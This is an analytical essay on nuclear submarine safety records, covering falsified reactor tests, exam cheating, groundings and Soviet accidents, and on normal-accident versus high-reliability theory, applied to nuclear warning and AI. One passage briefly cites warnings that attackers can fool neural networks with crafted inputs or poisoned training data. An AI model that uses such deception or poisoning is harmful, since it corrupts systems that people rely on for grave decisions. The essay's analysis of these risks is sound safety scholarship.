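The Navy designed the Ohio-class submarines to last 30 years and later extended that to 42. The oldest one still carrying nuclear missiles, USS Henry M. Jackson, entered service in October 1984 and reached that limit in October 2026. The first replacement, a Columbia-class submarine, was due in October 2027, but in 2025 Navy officials told Congress that it was running more than a year late. The Navy has planned to keep up to five Ohio-class submarines in service longer to cover the gap.

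The Columbia's reactor is further along. Houston told senators in April 2026 that the reactor core was entering serial production and that development of the reactor plant should finish in fiscal year 2027. The core is meant to last as long as the ship, which avoids a long mid-life refuelling and should let 12 Columbias do the work of 14 Ohios.

Shipyards are still a problem 12 years after the 2014 reviews. The recent GAO audit counted 15,000 operational days lost to late submarine repairs. These delays don't necessarily mean that missile submarines have missed patrols, because the Navy's yards usually give them priority over attack submarines.

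By 2008 the missile office had taken on several new programmes without extra civilian posts, and its leaders thought they needed about 10 percent more civilian staff. The office now has to prepare for the Columbia-class submarines, extend the life of the Trident missile again and fit a new warhead, the W93, while keeping the old submarines armed.

SUBSAFE should limit the direct danger from ageing hulls, since the Navy can restrict a submarine's depth or keep it in port. Doing so would leave fewer submarines at sea, and fewer missiles that a president could safely hold back while checking a warning.

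## Accident and misconduct investigations in three navies

Investigations of failures describe what people did on particular days. They are therefore a better test of whether crews follow the rules when no inspector is present than reviews such as the Schlesinger task force's, which mostly describe how an organization is supposed to work. Four US cases since 2005 have detailed public records. Two involve reactor work, and the other two involve submarines that ran into underwater mountains.

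### False water tests on USS Hampton

The water that cools a naval reactor must be very pure, because the wrong chemistry slowly corrodes the metal. Crews test it on a fixed schedule and log the results. In 2007 sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton skipped tests and made up the results. Other members of its squadron found out during a routine examination, according to HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks*. Investigators first thought the crew had missed daily checks for a little over a month. In their final report in March 2008, they traced false weekly tests back to November 2006, according to Fox News' *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined for fraud, cheating*. The reactor core was undamaged.

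Vice Admiral Jay Donnelly, who commanded the submarine force, said in remarks reposted by the blogger edschweppe that a group had worked together on the false tests. A second person's check protects against one sailor's mistake or laziness, but not against two sailors who agree to lie.

The investigators also found dozens of other integrity violations, including an officer's allegation that he and others had falsified exam scores or received answers in advance. *USS Hampton Investigation Report Released* (2008), a blog post by a former submarine engineer, quotes an admiral's finding that the captain "set unachievable standards", would not tolerate failure and berated people in public. The blogger thought some of the charges were "piling on", since investigators could find similar things even on the best-run submarines. In a small crew, for example, senior people have usually helped to write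 or review the exams they must take. If the blogger is right, the Hampton was less unusual than the punishments suggest.

The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors and dismissed the captain and chief engineer. Some of the crew of USS Scranton also feared their captain, and decided it was safer not to tell him about problems than to risk his anger, according to Navy Times' *The worst command* (2022).

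### Seven years of cheating at Charleston

In early February 2014 a sailor at the reactor school in Charleston, South Carolina, reported that someone had offered him the answers to an exam. Instructors had to pass it to qualify for one of the 11 posts on the team that runs a training reactor. Admiral John Richardson, then director of Naval Reactors, announced the case within about a day. When a reporter suggested that the case involved fewer than 20 people, Richardson called that "the ballpark figure" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Department of Defense Press Briefing with Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Greenert*, 2014).

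Investigators eventually implicated 78 sailors and found that the cheating had gone on since at least 2007. Burns (2014) reports in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that someone had taken a file containing five versions of the exam and all 600 answers from a Navy computer. Instructors passed it around by private email and thumb drive, and told each other which version to expect. The school used the versions in a predictable order and had barely changed the questions since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes.

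Richardson pointed out that candidates also had to satisfy a three-person oral board and pass a practical test, and that these instructors had already qualified as students and again at sea. The cheating therefore does not prove that incompetent people were running reactors, but it made good written results weak evidence of competence. Outsiders had not noticed the cheating, although a team from the Navy's inspector general had been examining the programme's exams and training for about four months when the sailor came forward.

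Sailors had also failed for years in their duty to report problems. *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that 32 people on the training ship knew about the scheme, and seven of them said they had kept quiet for fear of repercussions. The sailor who finally reported it had hesitated because he thought so many people were involved. News of cheating by Air Force missile officers changed his mind, partly because it made him more afraid of getting caught.

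The Charleston ring was already active when the Navy published its findings about the Hampton. It also continued after November 2010, when the Navy discovered cheating on the submarine USS Memphis, which lost about 10 percent of its crew to disciplinary measures. The Navy called the Memphis case a rare lapse, but some former officers told the Associated Press that other crews took shortcuts too, because the exams had become harder and had little to do with the job (*Navy dismisses nuclear-training cheating claims*).

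Richardson cleared 32 of the 78 Charleston sailors and removed 34 from the Navy. Another 10, suspected of being ringleaders, remained under criminal investigation. The training reactors were already shut down for maintenance, and he kept them off until he was satisfied with the corrections. The school tightened its control of the exams, and Richardson promised to reduce the pressure on instructors and strengthen ethics training.

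### USS San Francisco and the chart in the drawer

On January 8, 2005, the attack submarine USS San Francisco was traveling from Guam to Australia at full speed, 525 feet down, when it hit an underwater mountain. Of the 137 people aboard, one sailor died and 97 others reported injuries, according to Marine Link's *USS San Francisco Investigation Completed* (2005).

The mountain was missing from the chart in use, but other charts on board showed a hazard nearby. While planning the voyage, the navigation supervisor took one of these out of a drawer, decided that it was less detailed than the main chart and put it back (McMichael 2005, *Official report*). The digital navigation system also contained a warning, which nobody on watch noticed.

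About five hours before the collision, the depth sounder measured 4,992 feet of water under the keel, where the chart showed at least 7,200. Nobody acted on the difference. The crew took a sounding every 15 minutes. At 25 knots, the submarine covered more than six nautical miles between soundings, easily enough distance for a steep mountain to rise.

Inspectors had criticized the crew's navigation in January, August and October 2004, according to an internal mishap report that a newspaper obtained in April 2005. The faults included misuse of the depth sounder's warning system, poor review of charts and failure to highlight hazards. The squadron did not require the crew to report what it was doing to correct them. The web page *Nuclear Submarine, USS San Fransisco, runs into Seamount* reprints the newspaper's article.

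The mishap investigators also found that everyone on the navigation team had felt uneasy on first seeing the route through the Caroline Islands, which is the kind of doubt a questioning attitude is supposed to produce. Each of them then decided, without a careful assessment, that the route was safe.

The internal report put most of the blame on the crew but also criticized the squadron and the group above it. The official investigation, published in May, held the captain and the navigation team wholly responsible. The Navy removed the captain, punished six others and began a review of submarine navigation. In 2007 it issued a single manual to replace guidance spread across several documents.

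### USS Connecticut

The new manual did not prevent a very similar accident on October 2, 2021, when the attack submarine USS Connecticut hit an uncharted underwater mountain in a poorly surveyed part of the Indo-Pacific. The collision injured eleven people. Cavanaugh (2021) wrote in *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object* that a grounding at that speed and depth could have sunk the submarine.

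Cavanaugh, a rear admiral, had a team of 13 that interviewed 34 people. They found errors in planning, in the conduct of the watch and in the management of risk, and concluded that good work in any one of these areas could have prevented the accident:

- The captain approved a temporary route without a detailed review. Routes of this kind did not go through all of the navigation software's safety checks.
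- The navigation team failed to mark at least ten charted hazards near the site.
- Planners had settled on 16 knots, but the captain later increased the speed. The submarine was doing about 24.
- The quartermaster, who tracked the submarine's position, failed three times to get a depth reading and did not take the required action.
- Two hours before the grounding, the assistant navigator told the quartermaster to delete a "stay out" zone around a hazard. He gave no reason, and the quartermaster obeyed.

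Shortly before impact, the officer of the deck saw the seabed rising quickly on the depth sounder's trace and asked whether the instrument had "spiked". The quartermaster wanted to switch the sounder to a mode that would give a clearer reading but was easier for others to detect. The officer intended to ask the captain's permission, although the standing orders did not require it. He did not consider slowing down. He had the submarine climb at an angle of only one degree because the crew was finishing a cleaning session.

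The depth sounder's digital display made things worse by showing a large, steady depth and giving no alarm while the trace beside it showed the bottom coming up. Given the conflicting readings, the officer doubted the trace. Cavanaugh recommended changing the display's "coasting" algorithm, which apparently carried earlier readings forward.

The Connecticut's squadron had warned the captain in writing about "superficial self-assessment" in July 2020, and sent another formal letter in February 2021. In April 2021 the submarine hit a pier in San Diego. The squadron commander called the collision an anomaly, certified the crew's navigation and left the post a day later. That August, inspectors gave the crew false depth readings in a drill and rated the response satisfactory, even though the watch had not fully investigated why the readings were abnormal. Cavanaugh concluded that the crew "peaked"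 for inspections and let its standards slip between them.

The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Final Endorsement* (2022) listed 28 corrective actions, half of them already complete. Every submarine crew had a special navigation training session, and the force began to review its whole system for training and certifying submarines. It was also testing a selection process for captains that included a "360 review", which usually means asking subordinates and peers as well as superiors. Unlike the official report on the San Francisco, the endorsement also faulted the squadron. It acknowledged a tension between getting the Connecticut to sea on time and making sure it was ready.

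### Why navigation failed and the reactors did not

Neither grounding damaged the reactor enough to stop the submarine from getting home. The San Francisco returned to Guam under its own power, and Cavanaugh reported that the Connecticut's propulsion plant was unaffected. These outcomes might seem to suggest that the Navy's nuclear training works, but only for reactors.

The strongest evidence for that view is that the Connecticut's officer of the deck was also the ship's engineer, the officer in charge of the reactor department. His main job was to teach sailors to distrust odd readings, yet he explained one away when it came from the depth sounder. If reliability were simply a personal quality that training instils, he should have shown it in the control room too.

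Oversight probably explains part of the difference. Navigation had no authority comparable to Naval Reactors. The squadron that inspected a crew's navigation also had to get the submarine ready to deploy. In 2004 the San Francisco's crew did badly in three inspections and did not have to explain what it had fixed.

The tasks also differ. Engineers know where every pipe in a reactor plant goes, and instruments measure the plant's condition continuously. A navigator works from charts with large gaps and takes soundings sparingly because the sound can give the submarine away. The officer on the Connecticut had fewer independent readings to consult than a reactor operator with a doubtful temperature gauge, though he could have slowed down while he got a better reading.

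The reactor also gives people more time to correct their mistakes. The Hampton's crew falsified tests for most of a year without damaging the core, because bad water chemistry does its harm slowly. A few minutes of similar carelessness at 24 knots can wreck the bow. Sailors in reactor departments lied, colluded and kept quiet out of fear. Comparing only accidents exaggerates how much better they behaved than navigators, because some of the difference in accidents comes from the plant's safety margins.

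The aftermath of the two collisions doesn't settle the matter. On the San Francisco, the speed indicator stuck at 25 knots, and the engineer did not realize that the submarine had almost stopped. According to the mishap report, this could have led to the loss of the ship and crew if the forward ballast tanks had held less air. On the Connecticut, a sailor reported a burst oil line in the engine room, but the oil was cooking oil, and within about a minute the engineering officer of the watch established that there was no such leak.

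The two groundings show that a crew can be reliable at one dangerous task and careless at another on the same day. They cannot give a failure rate, because nobody investigates the many safe voyages that submarines make. A nuclear warning centre could recruit experienced reactor operators and still lack what helped them on board, including ample time, independent gauges and an outside authority that checked their work. Its analysts would be more like the navigator, working with incomplete information and little time.

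### HMS Vanguard

Britain's missile submarines have had fewer public investigations, so most of what outsiders know comes from short official statements and the press. In February 2009 HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided underwater in the Atlantic. Both were moving slowly, and nobody was hurt. The French navy first announced that its submarine had hit an object, probably a shipping container. The public learned of the collision about ten days later from a British newspaper.

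Both submarines were so quiet, as missile submarines are meant to be, that neither crew heard the other in time. NATO navies keep their submarines apart by assigning them separate areas of water, but France was then outside the alliance's military command and kept its patrol areas secret, even from Britain. Better training on either submarine might not have prevented the collision, because the crews lacked information that their governments held ashore and did not share. Afterwards the French defence minister suggested that the two countries could discuss their patrol zones. Neither government has published a full investigation. In 2015 William McNeilly, a British submariner, alleged that the damage was much worse than officials had admitted. The Royal Navy dismissed his wider claims about safety as unsubstantiated.

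Vanguard later spent more than seven years in a refit that should have taken about half as long. In early 2023 the press reported that shipyard workers had broken the heads off several bolts in the reactor compartment and glued them back on. The bolts held insulation around coolant pipes, and inspectors found the repair when one of the heads came off. Babcock, the contractor, said the work had not affected safety. As with the Hampton's water tests, the physical danger seems to have been small, but someone had hidden a fault that the rules required them to report.

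Another press report that year described the failure of the main depth gauge on a submarine of the same class. The submarine kept descending while the crew in its control room believed it was level. Engineers at the back of the boat noticed the true depth on a second gauge and raised the alarm. If the report is accurate, the separate gauge and the engineers' willingness to speak up may have prevented a disaster.

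### Three Soviet accidents

The Soviet navy had much worse accidents, and it kept most of them secret until the late 1980s or later. Three are especially relevant because two happened on missile submarines and two involved reactors.

K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. In July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of its two reactors lost its coolant through a leak. The designers had not provided a backup cooling system, so sailors went into the reactor compartment and welded together an improvised one. The system worked, but eight of the sailors died of radiation sickness within weeks. The leak was later attributed to mistakes in the shipyard, either careless welding or a test that put too much pressure on the pipes. The yard had built K-19 in a hurry to catch up with the Americans.

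In October 1986, seawater leaked into a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219 and reacted with the missile's liquid fuel. The explosion and fumes killed three men. When the crew could not shut down the reactor by remote control, a 20-year-old sailor, Sergei Preminin, lowered the control rods by hand and died in the compartment. The submarine sank three days later, northeast of Bermuda. The navy had already sealed another of the submarine's missile tubes after an accident in the 1970s, and according to some accounts the leaking tube had had problems before the voyage. Soviet officials blamed a collision with an American submarine, but the US Navy denied that there had been a collision.

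K-219 is also useful for checking how navies count reactor accidents. Because Preminin shut the reactor down, the sinking might not count under the wording that excludes Thresher and Scorpion from the American total.

In 1985, workers at a shipyard in Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, had just refuelled the submarine K-431 and were lifting the reactor lid again because it had not sealed properly. The control rods rose with the lid. By most accounts, a passing boat's wake rocked the floating crane, which pulled the rods up too far. The chain reaction ran out of control, and a steam explosion killed ten men. The fuel was new and contained few fission products; the contamination would have been far worse with used fuel. The main safeguard was a rule about how far the lid could rise, and the workers had not properly fitted the equipment meant to enforce it.

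### Changing one part at a time

Paul Bierly and J.C. Spender, the former naval officers who wrote the 1995 study of submarine culture, later joined Scott Gallagher to compare the American and Soviet programmes. *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations* (Bierly, Gallagher and Spender, 2008) is a qualitative case comparison of how each navy developed its attack submarines between 1970 and 2000. It examines how each side introduced new technology and how that affected operations, manufacturing and design, the use of limited resources, and culture.

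The US Navy used a "platform strategy", keeping a proven basic submarine and changing it in modules, for example by adding vertical missile tubes to the Los Angeles class. If something went wrong after a change, engineers had only a few possible causes to check. Crews could also apply what they had learned on one submarine to the next. The Soviets built several different types to test new ideas and pushed both their factories and their submarines to the limit.

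The Soviet approach produced the Alfa class, which was very fast and could dive very deep. It had a titanium hull, a reactor cooled by liquid metal, and enough automation to sail with a crew of about 30. But the Alfas broke down so often that the navy had retired all but one by 1990, according to *Innovation and safety in high-risk organizations*, an Oxford University Press article on the same comparison. Bierly and colleagues concluded that the American approach had drawbacks too, since it can hinder radical redesign and make a fleet less flexible.

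The Oxford University Press article counts at least 15 Soviet accidents after 1963 that destroyed a submarine or seriously damaged its reactor. It counts none for the US Navy, "though one submarine, the USS Scorpion, was lost". This comparison is uneven because the Soviet count includes lost submarines. Counting the Scorpion the same way gives the US Navy one accident, against at least 15 for the Soviets.

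Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. If both fleets had run the same risk for the same amount of time, the probability of a split of at least 15 to 1 in the Americans' favour would be about 1 in 3,900. If the Soviet fleet had run that risk for twice as long, the probability would still be only about 1 in 70. The true Soviet total may also be higher, since secrecy hid accidents for decades.

It is much harder to say what caused the gap. The Oxford University Press article credits open communication, power shared among several institutions, officials who dealt with more than one group, and Rickover's advocacy of safety. But the two navies differed in many other ways:

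| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | K-19 had no backup cooling, and K-219's missiles used liquid fuel, while American ones used solid fuel | Chazhma Bay was mainly a handling error |
| Money | The Soviet Union had a smaller economy and often neglected repair yards and bases | It could afford several types of submarine at once, including titanium ones |
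| Speed of building | The yard rushed K-19 to completion | The United States put 41 missile submarines into service in under eight years and lost none of them |
| Secrecy | Soviet crews could not learn from accidents that their navy hid from them | The US Navy also classifies reactor problems, though it circulates reports among its crews |

Some of these causes overlap with the practices that admirers credit. An organization with strong technical authority might have refused to send K-19 to sea without backup cooling, so the bad design may have resulted from weak organization. Statistical adjustment would not solve this problem even with better data, because there are only two programmes and they differed in nearly everything.

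Modular innovation explains the trouble with the Alfas well, but it has little to do with the accident at Chazhma Bay, where workers were refuelling an old type of submarine. K-19 sailed a decade before the period that Bierly and colleagues studied. The American programme was not always cautious either, since it had tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the 1950s. Applying the strategy to AI would require parts that engineers can change separately, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

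Navies with broadly similar technology have had very different accident records, so what people do affects how likely serious accidents on nuclear submarines are. The comparison does not show which American practice made the difference, or whether any of them would have been enough with Soviet reactors and shipyards. Britain is the closest thing to a third test. It has never lost a nuclear submarine, but its first, HMS Dreadnought, used an American reactor, and its later reactors drew on American designs. Because Britain also borrowed ideas about safety from the United States, its record could be due to either the technology or those ideas.

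## The theoretical dispute over whether these cases are counterexamples

The gap between the American and Soviet records suggests that people can make nuclear submarines much safer or much more dangerous. Perrow never denied that. He claimed that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident even under the best management, so anyone who cites the US Navy against him needs more than a low accident count. The argument has to run roughly like this:

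1. According to normal accident theory, a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody could foresee or prevent.
2. A naval reactor, or a missile submarine on patrol, is such a system.
3. The Navy has run these systems for so long that such an accident should have happened by now.
4. No such accident has happened.
5. Therefore the theory is false, and good organization can prevent the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

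### How soon is "sooner or later"?

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes accidents of this kind, which he calls system accidents, as inevitable but rare, though he never gave a rate. He blames most disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the shuttle Challenger, on large, avoidable mistakes. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its loose definitions leave serious doubt about which ones.

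Civilian power stations offer a rough comparison, because Perrow put them in the most dangerous corner of his chart of technologies. American companies have run them for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one system accident that melted much of a core, at Three Mile Island. At the same rate, the Navy's 7,700 reactor-years would have produced one or two such accidents on average, and the chance of none would be about one in five. If the partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor in 1966 also counts, the chance falls to about one in twenty. The record gives some reason to think that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones, but it is too short to show that they are immune to Perrow's kind of accident.

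### Is a naval reactor complex and tightly coupled?

Perrow's entry describes a complex system as one in which parts sit close together, one component may serve several others, and operators have indirect information and a limited understanding of what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, only one method will work, and people cannot easily improvise a substitute for something that fails.

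A naval reactor has some of these features. Its parts are crowded into a hull, and nobody can look at the core, so operators infer its condition from gauges. The reactor, the steam plant and the ship's electricity depend on each other. But engineers understand the plant very well, and operators control most of it directly. Rising warm water can cool the core while the crew works out what went wrong. NASA's benchmarking team thought the reactor was less tightly coupled than the submarine around it.

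Perrow also distinguished naval reactors from civilian ones. He wrote that the Navy's design was smaller and safer, and that the power industry scaled it up "to an unsafe level" to save money.

This defence of the theory could become circular. If Perrow's supporters can call any safe system loosely coupled, no safety record can count against the theory. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some technologies on his chart partly according to how often they had accidents. The naval reactor is a better case because engineers can test whether a core cools without pumps and don't need the accident record.

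The answer also depends on whether the system is the reactor or the whole submarine, because counting only reactors leaves out the loss of USS Thresher, the Navy's best example of what Perrow was describing. In the Navy's reconstruction, Thresher had a leak, a short circuit, a reactor shutdown and frozen air lines. The crew might have survived any one of these, but together they sank the ship. That looks very much like a system accident, although the yard had already found bad joints and could have looked for more.

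### Is a missile patrol?

Perrow's chart also puts nuclear weapons accidents in the same corner as nuclear power plants and military early warning. But the part of a patrol that guards against an unauthorized launch is fairly simple and loosely coupled. Several people must agree, they need information from outside the boat, and if any step fails the missile stays in its tube. The crew can take an extra hour without making an accidental launch more likely.

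The absence of unauthorized launches mainly shows that a slow procedure with several checks works in peacetime. Steering a submarine at high speed past poorly charted undersea mountains is much more tightly coupled than that procedure, and submarines have had serious accidents doing it. The launch record provides little evidence about the warning system ashore.

### Sagan's close calls

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan applied both theories to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Its publisher, Princeton University Press, says he used formerly classified archives to uncover a history of close calls.

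Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory. Slides from a lecture on the first chapter of Sagan's book, *Origens dos acidentes*, list several reasons to expect the optimists' theory to do well: nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, American leaders gave high priority to preventing accidental war, and the armed forces isolate, train and discipline their members. Sagan looked for situations where the two theories led to different predictions, then searched the records for signs of trouble.

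Robertson's review of *The Limits of Safety* lists the four cases: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the NORAD warning organization, the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland, and a nuclear alert in 1973. They mainly concerned bombers, land-based missiles, fighter aircraft and warning posts. Naval reactors and missile submarines had little part in them.

The Thule crash is Sagan's best evidence that redundancy can be dangerous. In January 1968 the Air Force had a B-52 circling near an early warning radar to make false alarms less likely. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether it was still there. A fire broke out on board, the crew bailed out, and the bomber crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. The ordinary explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit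 the radar, it could have caused a false alarm, because officers in the United States would have lost contact with both at once, as they expected to in a Soviet attack.

Another case shows how two harmless events can combine to cause a false alarm. On October 28, 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a real satellite came over the horizon. NORAD could rule out an attack only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

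According to Perrow, Sagan added two things to the theory: the limits on how much people can understand in such uncertain conditions, and the interests of the groups they belong to. These groups had reasons to deny responsibility, underreport problems and rewrite the history of an accident. This made it harder to learn from mistakes, and secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice. Safety also had to compete with pressure to keep forces ready and with what Perrow calls "macho" values.

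Similar things have happened in the Navy. Sailors hid the cheating at Charleston for years, and officials said very little about the missile accident at Bangor. But this does not show that submarines came as close to disaster as the bombers did.

Close calls are also hard to interpret. Leveson and colleagues write that readers could take Sagan's cases as proof of luck or of a well-defended system. Sagan recognized this problem as a catch-22, because the more accidents the safeguards stop, the better they appear to work. It helps to ask what stopped each accident. At Thule, the design of the bombs prevented a nuclear explosion, as engineers had intended, which supports the optimists, but Sagan can point out that only luck kept the falling bomber from hitting the radar.

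### The exchange of 1994

The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about Sagan's book in 1994, to which La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley project, contributed "A Strawman Speaks Up". Bourrier (2011) reports in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that La Porte denied that his group was competing with Perrow and said its research followed up on Perrow's. The group had wanted to know how certain organizations perform so well from day to day and had no interest in making recommendations. Rochlin had already worried that the label "high-reliability organization" implied an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

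Perrow disagreed that the Berkeley work was an offspring of his theory. He praised Sagan for bringing the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". He also suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", meaning they had become too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively.

This suspicion has some basis. The researchers decided in advance which organizations were highly reliable and needed those organizations' permission to study them. In a longer version of the article, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), Bourrier quotes Roberts's account of three researchers who spent five to ten days at a time at sea over three years. But Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many of them written after something had gone wrong, which contain little about ordinary days.

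Both methods have trouble isolating causes. Perrow complains that accident investigators blame the conditions they find at a wrecked plant without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. The same criticism applies to studies of safe organizations. A researcher who finds constant training on a safe carrier also needs to know how many dangerous organizations trained just as hard.

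La Porte's reply is a problem for people who use his work against Perrow. If the Berkeley group only described how some organizations perform well, its findings cannot show that any organization could prevent a system accident.

### The Leveson group's third position

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies system safety, and her colleagues argue that both sides misclassify systems. Rochlin and colleagues had presented their aircraft carrier study as a challenge to the expectation that organizations doing complex, tightly coupled work would eventually fail. Dulac and colleagues reply that the organizations celebrated for their safety were safe largely because their work was neither very complex nor tightly coupled.

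Dulac and colleagues' clearest example is air traffic control. Its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited how the sectors interact, and put enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake before it causes a collision. Carriers in peacetime can delay landings, send aircraft elsewhere or cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their operations. Dulac and colleagues point out that these organizations therefore don't meet Perrow's definition of complexity, so the cases are consistent with his theory.

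They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Backup parts add complexity, and they don't help if the same mistake disables all of them. In 1983 an airliner leaving Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left out the same small seals on each. But engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or separate parts that affect each other. For example, they can shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. They can also limit the damage from accidents they didn't foresee, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

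The criticism is fair to Perrow's arguments about redundancy, but it makes his position seem bleaker than it was. In his encyclopedia entry, he recommends abandoning some dangerous systems, scaling others back, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He even thought engineers might eventually make nuclear power plants highly reliable. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on these theories, Leveson addresses the same features as Perrow but has more confidence in engineering and organizational improvements. Perrow and Leveson disagree mainly about how often such improvements will be enough.

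A more important difference is over the meaning of "reliability". Leveson and colleagues define it as the probability that a component meets its specification, and safety as freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a normal vibration in the landing legs for contact with the ground and shut off the engines. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. A submarine crew that promptly carried out an authentic order based on a false warning would also be reliable in this sense, but the result would be a catastrophe.

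Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, then work out who or what enforces each one and what information those controllers need. In this approach, an accident often begins when a controller's picture of the system no longer matches reality. When her group modelled NASA's plans for returning to the Moon, it found that pushing to finish sooner would shorten the schedule by less than 2 percent, because of extra rework, and would make the design much less safe. The finding is a useful warning for managers, but it comes from a model and does not show that STAMP has reduced accidents.

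### SUBSAFE as system safety engineering

Leveson and colleagues write that SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, is the only organization they have found that seems to have succeeded in giving safety complete priority. They also note that no submarine had been lost through a lack of hull integrity in the programme's 45 years.

SUBSAFE fits their approach well. It starts with one hazard, flooding. The technical authority sets limits to control that hazard, and audits show whether people keep to them. Most of the protection therefore comes from controlling a known danger, and less from adding backups.

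Leveson and colleagues are cautious about copying SUBSAFE. Flooding is always disastrous to a submarine's mission, so safety and performance rarely conflict. The Navy also has a strict chain of command, no competitors that could drive it out of business, and more privacy than NASA when something goes wrong. These limits matter because SUBSAFE is a single success chosen for its record, and the group criticizes the Berkeley researchers for choosing organizations with good records and then crediting whatever practices they found there. SUBSAFE shows that engineers can control one well-understood hazard for decades, not that they can control every hazard.

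### A reactor plant and a warning system compared

The dispute matters for AI because warning systems differ from reactors in the ways that Perrow and the Leveson group both consider important:

| Feature | Reactor plant | Nuclear warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Engineers can calculate how the core behaves and test the result | Physics explains what a sensor detects but not what another government intends |
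| Frequent feedback | Gauges respond each time an operator changes the power | Analysts see tests, space launches and false alarms, but have never seen a nuclear missile attack |
| Self-regulation | Hotter water slows the chain reaction | Precautions on one side can alarm the other |
| Time to act | Designers can add margins that give operators longer | The missile's flight time sets the limit |
| An adversary who deceives | Nobody is trying to make the core look safe | An attacker may hide, jam or imitate signals |
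| A safe state | Usually shutdown with continued cooling | No single response is safe whether the alarm is true or false |

These reactors regulate themselves through their water. Their uranium splits most readily when it absorbs slow neutrons, and the water slows the neutrons down. If the water gets hotter, it expands, fewer neutrons slow down and the power falls. Between nuclear rivals, alerts can instead reinforce each other. If one country puts its bombers on alert because of a doubtful signal, the other may detect the bombers and raise its own alert, which makes the first signal look more convincing.

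The lack of feedback is just as serious. A reactor operator makes many small adjustments and soon finds out whether each had the expected effect. Warning analysts can learn from false alarms, but they have never experienced a real attack, so they can't learn from one which signs they would miss. Their knowledge falls far short of the "nearly full knowledge" of the Berkeley organizations.

Deception also makes past data less useful. Horowitz and colleagues warn that an attacker can design false data that a neural network will misidentify with high confidence, or corrupt the network's training data. Inspectors checking for loose wires and worn valves don't face an opponent who adapts to fool them.

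Dulac and colleagues suspect that combat makes even well-trained crews less reliable, and they cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew had modern radar and had to identify an approaching aircraft within minutes, a task closer to nuclear warning than any work in a reactor compartment.

### When no choice is safe

On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can stop a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this is safe because the sailor can only stop landings, not authorize them. The pilot climbs away into fairly empty airspace and tries again. Breaking off a landing is riskier at a busy airport, where some pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

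Reactor operators usually have a similar option. An unnecessary shutdown means losing time and propulsion, but it greatly reduces the heat that could melt the core. In nuclear warning, believing a false alarm could start a war, and dismissing a real one could leave a country without its leaders and much of its ability to respond.

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the loss from acting on a false alarm and *M* the loss from ignoring a real one. Acting has the lower expected loss when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

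Suppose an unnecessary reactor shutdown is a thousandth as bad as a meltdown. The operator should then shut down if the chance of real danger is above about 1 in 1,000. The estimate can be very rough, because almost any serious doubt leads to the same decision. In nuclear warning, launching on a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack would both be disastrous. If they were equally bad, a president would have to judge whether an attack was more likely than not, and a small error in that judgment could reverse the decision.

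Redundancy also works differently without a safe state. Heimann (1993), writing about the Challenger disaster, developed a theory of organizational reliability that accounts for both kinds of error. For example, two independent sensors might each give a false alarm 1 percent of the time and miss 1 percent of attacks. If an alert requires both sensors, false alarms fall to 0.01 percent, but misses rise to almost 2 percent. If either sensor is enough, the figures are reversed. Reactor designers can often accept more false alarms, but warning officials face the consequences of both errors.

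Hidden submarines reduce the problem because a president who waits can still retaliate, which makes *M* smaller. If ignoring a real attack were a tenth as bad as acting on a false alarm, the president should act only if an attack was more than about 91 percent likely. This is the kind of loosening the Leveson group recommends. It requires the submarines and their communications to survive, but it does not require more accurate analysts or software.

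### What survives of Perrow's claim

Perrow's claim was about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A naval reactor is at most a borderline example of such a system, and a submarine's launch procedure is not one, so the naval cases do not refute his claim. They do refute the popular idea that any hazardous technology will cause a catastrophe within a few decades, however well people manage it.

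The cases do not confirm Perrow's claim either. Nuclear warning is much closer to the kind of system he had in mind, and it has produced false alarms for more than sixty years without causing a nuclear launch. Because Perrow did not say how often accidents should occur, that record cannot show whether he was wrong or the world has been lucky.

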